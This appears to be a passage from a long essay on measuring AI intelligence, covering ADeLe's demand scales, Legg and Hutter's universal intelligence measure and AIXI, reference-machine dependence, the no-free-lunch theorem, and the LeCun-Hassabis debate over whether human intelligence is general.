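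One way to enforce this is to require that the translation between interfaces be reversible, so that no information is lost, but a reversible translation can still make a task harder or easier. If we scramble the pixels of Talon's panels according to a fixed rule, anyone who knows the rule can restore them, but a child will see only noise. If we give a program a list with one line for each dot, it has hardly any visual work to do. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recognise that translation can take computation and say that interfaces need further limits. But for a bat and a program, it's hard to say how much of the work belongs to the task and how much to the interface. Contextual variables cause a closely related problem in comparisons between animals.

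Hernández-Orallo's group gave an early version of a universal test to people and simple learning programs. The exercises were identical, but the people saw graphics while the programs received symbols. The people did not clearly outperform the programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly", and suggested possible reasons, including the test's simple patterns and lack of social behaviour.

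They were probably right, since nobody thinks those programs were as intelligent as people. But they judged the test by a prior belief about who is more intelligent. The first thermometer makers did something similar when they checked that their instruments read higher for things that felt hotter. This works when everyone already agrees on the answer, as with boiling water and ice, but not for a machine whose rank is in dispute.

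The Animal-AI environment, released in 2019, reduces the problem by giving every player the same simulated body. The player searches a three-dimensional arena for food, among walls, ramps and transparent barriers, in tests modelled on animal experiments. In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 AI systems. The two groups were about equally good at basic navigation. The children did much better on tests that required taking a detour or remembering food that had gone out of sight, and both groups did badly at using tools.

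In 2024, Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues let language models control the body by writing simple movement commands. The models completed some of the tasks without special training, but children did better. Those models are well out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The comparison also doesn't fully separate ability from interface, because a child reacts to a moving scene, while the models had to plan from images and write out their movements.

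### ADeLe, and the return of the human population

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, 2025) replaces a single number for difficulty with 18 scales. Its system, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), gives each question a level from 0 to 5+ on each scale. Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as attention, logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowing what one doesn't know. Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and its "volume", which is based on how long a fully competent person would need, much like METR's measure. A 19th number records how hard it is to guess the right answer.

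For example, the researchers suggest that asking where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Each scale has a written guide with three sample questions per level. OpenAI's GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900 question-and-scale pairs and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting human ratings was 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

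An AI system's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, a 2024 model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower the model's average below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. This is an advantage over an ordinary benchmark score, which changes whenever someone adds harder questions.

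The levels also help predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a simple statistical program to make this prediction from the 19 numbers. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but scored 0.79 on new tasks and 0.69 on new benchmarks.

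Predictions were less successful for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the score dropped from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because they had too few very hard questions. The best models answered a good share of the level 5 questions correctly, and AI has improved a lot since then.

Zhou and colleagues call their scales "absolute" because a model's ability doesn't depend on which other models they test. But the levels are based on how many people can answer a question. At level 3, a random sample of 1,000 people should have a 95% chance of including at least one who can answer it, and at level 4 the sample has to be 10,000. This means about three people in 1,000 can answer a level 3 question, and about three in 10,000 can answer a level 4 question. Level 4 in logic is comparable to level 4 in history because both are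 defined relative to the human population.

A unit based on humans can be useful for measuring other things. A foot works for measuring a whale, but its length no longer depends on people's feet, whereas the proportion of people who can solve an equation changes with schooling. The researchers also didn't give most of these questions to thousands of people. They used education statistics to set the knowledge scales and applied the same rule of thumb to the rest, so the population is largely imagined.

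A follow-up, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), tries to replace the rule of thumb with estimates. It starts from questions with known human success rates, then uses a language model to adjust for who took the tests and estimate how a random member of "today's world population" would do. This makes the unit more accurate but ties it more closely to humans living today.

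Basing levels on human success rates also limits how far the scale can go. If only one person in a world of eight billion can answer a question, the 95% rule puts it at a little over level 10. If nobody can answer it, human success rates can't determine its level or whether it is harder than another question nobody can answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a second set of guides for levels 5 to 10 and above. There would still need to be another way to order the questions that no human can answer, which are the ones that would best distinguish a superintelligence from a very good expert.

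Chen doubts that any scale could do this, arguing that the complexity of a task "varies among test takers" and that no single definition can measure it precisely. Differences in hardware make the problem worse for AI, but Chen thinks it exists even between two people. This is a convincing objection to measuring difficulty with a single number, but a less convincing one to ADeLe, which keeps a question's demands fixed and lets test-takers' abilities vary.

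Suppose one system has abilities of 2 in history and 4 in logic, and another has the reverse. A question that demands level 4 history and level 1 logic will be hard for the first system and manageable for the second. Swapping the demands reverses the result. Each question's demand levels are the same for every system, but which question is harder depends on the system. ADeLe also covers only written questions so far, so it cannot score Talon.

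## Scoring an agent on every computable task

Someone has to choose the questions that ADeLe rates. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to avoid such choices by scoring an agent on every task a computer could set, which is close to the most literal reading of "all tasks". Marcus Hutter had been working on the theory behind the measure since about 2000. Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind, where researchers used the measure in 2026 to ground a definition of superintelligence.

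### The formula

After reviewing definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An *agent* chooses actions, and an *environment* responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar if it is right. The guess is the action, the coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. They think almost any game, puzzle or test fits this pattern.

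The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V is between 0 and 1. Suppose a correct guess in the coin game is worth half a point in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on. An agent that always guesses one head has a V of 0.5, and an agent that guesses at random has a V of about 0.33.

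K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, on a chosen reference machine. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth, and a 20-bit environment about a millionth.

The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and the total would be infinite. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but it gives 58 when k is 5. A person who answers 58 has found a rule that fits, but most of us would still mark the answer wrong. Legg and Hutter's weighting similarly rewards agents that expect simple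 rules.

A complex environment need not be difficult. It could behave in intricate ways and still give the full reward whatever the agent does. This task would be trivial on Hernández-Orallo's scale, which measures the complexity of the solution. Legg and Hutter would give it a tiny weight, because they count the complexity of the environment.

### From Deep Blue to AIXI

The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it does well in only one environment, which is fairly complex. A crude learning program scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. It keeps a table of which action has produced the best rewards after each observation, follows the table 90% of the time, and otherwise acts at random.

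The crude program fails when it gets a reward only for doing the opposite of what it did last time, because it doesn't remember its last action. A version with a longer memory succeeds. Both fail on a simulated playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a little at every step, while climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down. Climbing and then sliding earns about five times as much as resting for two steps, but the agent has to look two steps ahead to notice. Each improvement in memory or foresight raises the score. Legg and Hutter say it is usually hard to work out which of two more complicated agents would score higher.

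The highest-scoring agent is AIXI, which Hutter had described earlier. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, taking into account what it might do later. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment, and the rest of the calculation would also take far too long.

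Legg and Hutter don't know what people would score. They expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but suggest that they might not do much better than some learning algorithms overall, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses. Until we know how humans score, the test is of limited use as a measure of superintelligence, even if it is clear which agent scores highest.

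### The ranking depends on the reference machine

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent X earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent Y earns 0.2 and 0.9. On one reference machine, the first environment has a complexity of 2 bits and the second has 6, while on another machine these values are reversed.

| Reference machine | Weight of first environment | Weight of second environment | X's score | Y's score |
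|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/64 | 0.227 | 0.064 |
| B | 1/64 | 1/4 | 0.039 | 0.228 |

X is far more intelligent than Y on machine A and far less intelligent on machine B, although neither agent's behavior changes. A change of only one bit would also reverse the ranking, because X wins if the first environment is one bit simpler than the second, and Y wins if they are equally complex.

The *invariance theorem* limits how much Kolmogorov complexity can depend on the reference machine. Any general-purpose computer can run a program that simulates any other. If the simulator is c bits long, switching machines adds at most c bits to the complexity of any object. This hardly matters for long objects. For example, a 100-character simulator is about 800 bits, which is negligible next to the complexity of a million random digits.

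The theorem doesn't keep the score stable across machines, because the score uses complexity as an exponent. Adding a fixed number of bits to K divides the weight by a fixed factor, which has 241 digits for 800 bits. The environments with the most weight have the shortest programs, which may be much shorter than 800 bits. Machines A and B satisfy the theorem, since no complexity changes by more than 4 bits between them.

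Müller shows in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* how easily someone could rig a reference machine. If a coin is tossed a million times, the shortest program that prints the results on an ordinary machine is almost certainly about a million bits long. A rigged machine could print those same results whenever its input is the single bit 0. If the input starts with 1, it ignores that bit and runs the rest as an ordinary program. This machine can compute everything the ordinary one can, using programs one bit longer, but the million random tosses are now among its simplest outputs because a one-bit program prints them.

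Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine, and Hutter later helped show how serious this problem could be.

### Making the best agent score near the bottom

AIXI gets the highest possible score only if we score it with the same reference machine it uses. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that an AIXI built on a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

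Leike and Hutter choose any policy that a computer could follow, then build a reference machine that gives a large weight to a particular environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but if the agent ever departs from it, the agent never gets any reward again. Leike and Hutter call the resulting weights the *dogmatic prior*.

Suppose AIXI starts out 99% sure that the threat is real. It expects a reward of 0.02 if it follows the policy. If it abandons the policy, it expects the maximum reward of 1 if the threat is false and 0 if the threat is real, for an average of 0.01, so it obeys. While it obeys, it sees exactly what it would see if there were no threat, so it stays 99% sure and never finds out whether it was right.

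This can't happen to a program that only makes predictions, because it receives the correct symbol after each prediction. Leike and Hutter note that changing the reference machine adds at most a constant number of wrong predictions for a computable sequence. AIXI, however, receives the results only of the actions it takes, so it may never get evidence that another action would have been better. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, a task gives one point for each bit predicted correctly. AIXI with the wrong dogmatic prior gets a third of the bits right, while coin flips would get half right.

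To get AIXI close to the minimum score, Leike and Hutter make it imitate the worst possible agent, a version of AIXI that tries to earn as little reward as possible. No computer can run this agent either, but a finite table can list what it would do for enough steps that the remaining rewards are negligible. An AIXI that is dogmatic about this table will do almost as badly as the worst agent.

We can also keep AIXI unchanged and choose a scoring under which it does badly. We pick a reference machine that gives 99% of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first move earns nothing forever and any other first move earns the maximum forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

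The dogmatic prior can just as easily give a poor agent a high score. It puts nearly all the weight on an environment that punishes any departure from the chosen policy, so an agent that follows the policy will score almost as high as any agent can. Such a prior exists for every computable policy, including doing nothing. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, there is also a reference machine on which all agents get the same score, because the environment scrambles their actions at random before responding.

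### No agent wins everywhere

Since the trouble comes from the weights, we might drop them and ask whether one agent dominates another across all computable environments. An agent that no other agent dominates is *Pareto optimal*. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent is, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

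If two agents sometimes act differently, we can give them the same observations and rewards until their actions first differ, for example when one goes left and the other goes right. We can write a program that replays those observations and rewards, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that goes left and no reward forever to an agent that goes right. The agent that goes left does better in this environment. If we swap the rewards, the agent that goes right does better. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because each agent has some in which it does better than the other.

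The program needs only a finite list of observations and rewards and the name of one action, so a computer can run it even if no computer can run either agent. The result therefore covers AIXI, and also people as far as we can treat a person as an agent of this kind. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) extends the proof to agents that make some choices at random.

No machine can outperform humans at all computable tasks, regardless of its intelligence or computing power. A machine can avoid ever losing to a particular person only by doing exactly what that person would do, in which case it never outperforms them either.

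Arbital's condition that nobody should be able to think of a better plan than a superintelligence's may still hold despite this result. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which someone points to twenty $10 notes one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" Saying yes wins the note. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes again, and in the thirteenth round this gets the player shot. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. The dim player did better without having a better plan, since nothing in the first twelve rounds hinted at the gun. Arbital's condition compares plans by how well we should expect them to work, so the sensible player meets it. But what we should expect depends on how likely we think various environments are, so the comparison still depends on the weights we give them.

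### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and others proved several versions of the *no-free-lunch theorem* in the 1990s. One version is about searching for the best value of an unknown function. It covers every function from a finite set of points to a finite set of values, and search methods that check points one at a time, without repeats. If all the functions are weighted equally, every search method has the same average performance after any given number of checks.

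The version for learning is easier to picture. Suppose there are three mushrooms, each either edible or poisonous, so there are eight possibilities. A learner finds out that the first two are edible. That leaves two possibilities, one where the third mushroom is edible and one where it is poisonous. If all eight possibilities were equally likely, any guess about the third mushroom has a 50% chance of being right. The same would be true after a million edible mushrooms. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the general result that, averaged over all possibilities, no classification method beats random guessing on cases it hasn't seen. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) restates this in terms of counting. For any given amount of error, every learning method makes that much error in the same number of possible situations.

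The theorem needs the equal weights. Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition for search in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. All search methods tie on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling the values of any function in the set among the points gives a function that is also in the set.

Real problems rarely meet this condition. On a map of a real landscape, neighbouring points usually have similar heights, so walking uphill is a sensible way to look for a summit. If we shuffle the heights, walking uphill is no better than jumping to random points. A set that contains real landscapes but not their shuffled versions isn't closed, so one search method can be better than another on it.

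Closed sets are also rare. With three points and two possible values, there are eight functions, which form 255 nonempty sets. Only 15 of these are closed. With four points, 31 of 65,535 are closed.

The theorem refutes one reading of the definition of superintelligence, in which a machine outperforms people on average across all conceivable problems, weighted equally. On that average, nothing does better than random guessing, including people. This is a good reason not to use the average. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that it treats entirely random data as just as likely as data with some structure, which would make general intelligence impossible, contrary to all our experience. Critics have pointed out that this argument is circular, because our experience is evidence about the future only if the future resembles the past.

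Wolpert argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that knowing real-world problems are not all equally likely doesn't tell us which method to use. Problems can be unequally likely in many ways, and a method that does better under some of them does worse under the others, so we have to say which problems are more likely.

Legg and Hutter reply, correctly, that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight environments equally. But their weights come from the reference machine, and on some machines doing nothing is almost the best policy. They avoid the theorem by making the kind of choice Wolpert says we have to make, and the formula doesn't determine what that choice should be.

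### Do simple environments count too much?

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects to the weights even if everyone agrees on the reference machine. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those at or below 100 bits determine almost the whole score. The 100-bit figure is a rule of thumb because the true cutoff depends on the machine, but there is always a cutoff. The weights of all the environments add up to no more than 1, so a finite set of environments determines all but a thousandth of a point of the score.

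If a program for the task of playing chess against a decent opponent needs at least 1,000 bits, then winning every game adds at most about 10⁻³⁰¹ to an agent's score. The agent would gain far more from a tiny improvement at a 20-bit game like alternating between two buttons. Medicine and diplomacy would presumably need much longer programs than chess, so an agent could be hopeless at both and still have a score that matches the maximum to hundreds of decimal places.

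Simple environments can be very hard, so the objection is weaker than it looks. For example, a short program can specify a perfect chess opponent. An agent that did well in nearly all simple environments would have to cope with some extremely demanding ones. Legg and Hutter also argue that such an agent would do reasonably well in many complex environments. This is plausible if the agent succeeds through a general ability to learn, but not if it has memorised the answers. They accept memorised answers, though, and say an absurdly large table of answers would count as intelligent if it worked.

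For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure that includes running time, such as the one behind the C-test. A computer could then calculate the weights. But environments whose short programs run for a very long time would get less weight, including some of the hardest simple environments.

### Looking for a natural machine

The most common reply to the reference machine problem is to use only natural machines. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the machine's own complexity. They expect the choice between simple machines to make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents, and say that the order of their own simple agents wasn't particularly sensitive to it. This is a strong reply to Leike and Hutter, whose proofs all use machines designed to produce the problem. None of those proofs shows that switching between two ordinary programming languages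 would change which of two capable AI systems is ranked as more intelligent. But under this approach the formula isn't enough, because someone has to judge which machines are natural.

Another idea is to fix one respectable machine and allow only machines that can simulate it, and that it can simulate, with short programs. Someone would still have to choose that machine, but the rule would exclude Müller's rigged machine, because an ordinary computer would need all million coin tosses to simulate it. The rule is less effective against the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter calculate that a machine with that prior can run ordinary programs with only 7 extra bits, if the favoured policy has to be worth more than 0.01 for AIXI to follow it. To simulate that machine, an ordinary one needs little more than a description of itself and of the policy, which is short if the policy is to do nothing.

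Müller tried to find natural machines without relying on anyone's judgement. After a computer reads one bit of its input, it behaves like some other computer. If we keep feeding it random bits, it takes a random walk through the set of all computers. The rigged machine turns into the ordinary one as soon as it reads a 1, while the ordinary machine must read about a million particular bits to turn into the rigged one. Müller therefore hoped the walk would spend most of its time at natural machines. The share of time spent at each machine would then measure how natural it is.

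Unfortunately, the walk never settles into stable shares. Müller showed this by constructing an endless sequence of computers, each a slightly modified copy of the one before. The walk moves from the first to the second with probability 1/2, from the second to the third with probability 3/4, from the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that starts at the first computer has at least a 29% chance of following the sequence forever and never coming back.

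The walk does settle down in some smaller sets of computers, but then we have to choose the set. Müller also found a more general obstacle. Suppose we relabel the outputs, so that every computer that used to print 10111 now prints 01000, and vice versa. Each computer can still imitate the same others as before, so we can't work out which labels are natural from which computers can imitate each other. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His argument doesn't prove this for every possible attempt, but Leike and Hutter still saw no solution five years after his paper appeared.

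### Judging agents in the long run

*Asymptotic optimality* is a standard for all computable environments that doesn't depend on the reference machine. An agent meets it if, in every environment, its expected future reward gets closer and closer to the best achievable from the same position. Leike shows that a method called Thompson sampling achieves a version of this. The agent picks an environment at random, weighted by how likely each one seems, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. AIXI fails the same standard because it eventually rates its current strategy as good enough and stops exploring.

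Leike recognises that asymptotic optimality is a strange standard for superintelligence. It ignores any finite period, so an agent could behave stupidly for a billion years and still qualify. It also ignores traps. An agent that falls into a trap it can't escape still counts as optimal, because no agent could do better from there. Worse, an asymptotically optimal agent has to try every trap in case it leads to a large reward, so a person who refuses to taste an unknown mushroom would fail the standard.

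### Restricting the tasks

A more drastic reply is to score agents only on the tasks people care about instead of on every computable task. Dominance is then possible again. A calculator dominates unaided people at multiplying ten-digit numbers, and no buddy environment can change this if only multiplication counts. The no-free-lunch theorem also stops applying, unless the remaining tasks are closed under permutation.

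However, we can't get the same result by excluding complicated environments. Leike and Hutter point out that a buddy environment needs only a finite number of internal states, and when two agents disagree on their first move, it is about as simple as an environment can be. We would have to exclude it on the grounds that nobody cares about it. This brings back "of interest" from Bostrom's definition, and someone has to decide what is interesting.

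Alexander gives a reason to keep some tasks that nobody will ever face. A world-champion chess player on the sinking *Titanic* will almost certainly never play again, but we might still count their chess skill as part of their intelligence. This seems right for chess, which takes skill and which people have played, but the argument is much weaker for an environment that rewards an agent forever because it once went left.

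Alexander's own proposal treats the environments as voters. Each votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, by however small a margin. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that if there are finitely many voters, any voting rule that meets two mild conditions always follows a single voter's preferences. Intelligence would then mean doing well in one environment, where an agent that ignores everything it sees can match any rival by repeating the rival's moves from memory.

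With infinitely many voters, some rules avoid this and still put all agents in a consistent order, but logicians have proved that nobody can write down an example of such a rule. The order also depends on which environments vote and on the rule used to count the votes, so agent A can beat agent B in one election and lose to it in another. Alexander accepts this, and suggests that different electorates may measure different types of intelligence.

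## Whether human intelligence is general enough to be the standard

If only the tasks people care about count, then human needs and human imagination decide which tasks those are. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks AI researchers have overlooked this and mistaken a specialised mind for a general one. On a podcast in December 2025 he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". People seem general to themselves, he said in remarks that Fast Company (2025) quotes, because there are many problems they can't even imagine. LeCun had called the term AGI a misnomer on similar grounds in a Paris talk that February, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*

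Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, means doing well in every computable environment. By general intelligence, Hassabis meant the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains can do this because they are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program and never run out of memory. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent.

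In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors published a longer version of his case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution shaped people to survive in the physical world, and that people adapt well only to the kinds of task that survival required. They deny that humans have either general or universal intelligence as Hassabis uses the terms.

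### Unlimited time and memory

A person with a pencil and enough paper and time can carry out any computer program by hand, so Hassabis is right about what is possible in principle. But if a chess program performs a billion steps before each move, a person doing one step per second without sleep would need almost 32 years per move. A home computer from 1980, given unlimited memory, could also run any program, and nobody thinks this made it intelligent. An ability that such simple machines share can't show that brains are what Hassabis called "extremely general".

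Running a program is also easier than working out which program to run. The claim that a brain or a computer could learn anything computable is false if taken literally, by an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computer program that tries to predict the next bit of a sequence, 0 or 1, we can write a second program that runs the first and prints the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program gets every bit wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. If brains are Turing machines, each brain has a sequence like this that it can never learn. Being unable to predict such a contrived sequence is no great handicap, but it means that no brain or computer is general in quite the sense Hassabis described.

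Hassabis's better evidence is that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", but no early human gained anything from being able to do calculus or land an aeroplane. These skills probably draw on older ones, such as planning and handling objects. But if the range includes whatever people can learn, the claim that people learn only within it is circular. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same complaint about definitions that treat humans as the model of generality.

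### Whether tools count

A brain has limited memory, so a person can't act as a Turing machine without paper. Hassabis's argument therefore treats tools as part of human ability. This is reasonable, but it changes other comparisons too. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that if human intelligence were general, nobody could buy a $30 gadget that beats them at chess. But if tools count as part of human ability, a person using the gadget plays as well as the gadget does.

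If people can use any tool, however, superintelligence is impossible by definition, because no machine can outperform a person who has that machine. If they can use no tools, they lose writing, and with it most of science. Practical comparisons have to allow some tools but not others. METR, for example, gives its professionals roughly the same tools as the AI.

When judging a person's intelligence, it is harder to discount culture than gadgets. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, learned from books, rivals and chess computers, and nobody can separate their contribution from the rest of his skill. The 747 raises a different problem, because no single person could design and build one. Thousands of people did it together, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes organisations.

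### How narrow are people?

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that people can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of all possible functions. For example, there are about 10³⁰ possible pictures that are ten pixels wide and ten pixels high, with every pixel either black or white. There are 2 to the power of 10³⁰ functions that label each of these pictures "yes" or "no". Nearly all of them are lists of labels with no pattern, and all the computers on Earth together couldn't store even one such list.

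The arithmetic is correct, but the share of functions a system can represent is a poor measure of how narrow it is. That share is practically zero for a person, a cat, a calculator and a data centre, so we can't use it to judge which of them is more general. Counting functions this way also gives a random list of labels the same weight as the function that picks out pictures of the letter A. The no-free-lunch theorem, which LeCun cites in the interview as a reason no intelligence can be completely general, relies on the same equal weighting. According to Fast Company, others reply that people can fail at many tasks and still be generalists compared with a calculator. That seems right, since generality can come in degrees.

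Human failures at tasks with simple solutions are much better evidence for LeCun's view. People are bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads, though the method is short and simple. LeCun mentions that filling in tables of logarithms was once a career for mathematicians, and that science-fiction writers used to imagine testing a robot's intelligence by asking it to solve an integral. Computers now do both far better than people.

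The main example is chess. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, because programs that play much better run on ordinary computers and are no longer difficult to write. LeCun's explanation is that people can't remember enough of the branching possibilities to search them properly. But if losing to a stronger player means that someone isn't good at chess, today's best program will stop being good once somebody writes a better one. The only standard that doesn't depend on other players is perfect play, and nobody knows how far either Carlsen or the programs are from it.

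The chess example also mixes up capability and generality, which universal psychometrics measures separately. Losing at chess shows that people have limited capability. They would lack generality if they failed at tasks *easier* than others they can do. Whether such tasks exist depends on how difficulty is measured. A computer needs far more arithmetic to recognise a face than to multiply two ten-digit numbers, so if difficulty is measured in computing steps, people fail at the multiplication despite managing the harder task of recognising faces. METR measures difficulty by human working time and ADeLe by the proportion of people who succeed, so on these scales people look general almost by construction.

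### Does Moravec's paradox hold?

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that what is easy for people tends to be hard for computers, and vice versa. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or do intelligence tests like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed this to evolution. The parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement have been evolving for a billion years, he argued, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. According to Melanie Mitchell in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky summed up the problem as "easy things are hard". When researchers call a game such as Go challenging, Mitchell asks for whom it is challenging.

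The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the general claim. A proper test would need a sample of all tasks, including ones that people and machines both find easy and ones that both find hard. These are some of his examples:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | judging how bright a picture is; tic-tac-toe | playing football |
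| Hard for people | searching the web | predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

AI researchers rarely discuss tic-tac-toe, because it is too easy to be interesting, or predicting stock prices, because nobody is making much progress. Suppose we had 100 tasks, with 25 in each of four groups: easy for both humans and machines, hard for both, easy only for humans, and easy only for machines. We could not predict how hard a task is for machines from how hard it is for humans. But if we ignored the first two groups, the remaining 50 tasks would perfectly fit Moravec's paradox, that what is easy for humans is hard for machines and vice versa.

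At least one set of measurements shows that Moravec's paradox isn't a general law. Nguyen and Fithian found that the METR tasks that took people longer were also harder for AI, except in the middle of the range, where the relationship was flat. Those tasks are mostly software work, so the results don't refute what Moravec wrote about perception and movement.

The paradox has become less true even in perception and movement. Narayanan notes that people used to cite computer vision as an example, until deep learning greatly improved object recognition around 2012. At a 2026 competition in Beijing, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). Yet no robot can reliably do a whole load of laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing the shirts. Laundry is harder for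 a robot than sprinting because a shirt, unlike a running track, changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

In September 2026 the robotics company Figure sent its humanoid robots into 30 homes they had never seen, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*), or 237 out of 420 (爱范儿, 2026, *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活*). Most adults would presumably manage nearly all of them, so household chores still fit the paradox. But without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, robots with the same hardware and task training succeeded only 9% of the time. Much of the difficulty seems to have been a lack of relevant experience, which people get from evolution and childhood.

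A skill's evolutionary age can't by itself explain how hard the skill is for machines. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that basic communication is an old skill, yet computers far surpass people at it if we measure the amount of information exchanged. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) breaks Moravec's paradox into four factors that researchers can estimate: how much people differ at a task, how much data exists, how hard the skill is to put into words, and how much more efficiently brains learn it than neural networks do. The first factor relies on the idea that evolution has made nearly everyone good at the oldest skills. This breakdown is more useful than the slogan that what is easy for people is hard for machines, because a task such as folding towels can become easier for machines when data becomes available, even though it is no easier for people than before.

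Even if the paradox were entirely true, it would be an odd argument that humans in particular are specialised. If people are specialised because chess is easier for computers, then computers are also specialised, because laundry is easier for people.

### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues say that a useful definition of AGI must pass three tests. The goal must be *feasible*, meaning possible in theory. The definition must be *consistent*, so anything it calls general must be general. It must also be *assessable*, with a clear way to measure progress. The definitions they test include two not yet discussed. The AI researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it already knew and how much practice it had. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind require AGI to perform at or above the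 human level on a wide range of tasks.

| Definition | Test it fails | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks: match a well-educated adult | consistent | human thinking isn't general |
| Hassabis: almost any cognitive task humans can do | consistent | leaves out physical and non-human tasks |
| Chollet: efficiency at acquiring skills | consistent | he says humans are general only "in a limited sense" |
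| Morris: broad range and high performance | feasible | finite resources |
| Legg and Hutter: achieve goals in many environments | feasible | finite resources |
| OpenAI: most economically valuable work | assessable | the list of tasks keeps growing |

Goldfeder and colleagues list OpenAI's wording twice, which is careless in a paper about imprecise definitions. The other entry credits the wording to Morris and colleagues and fails it for inconsistency. The two verdicts don't contradict each other, because, as they explain, a definition can fail several tests and they give only one reason for each.

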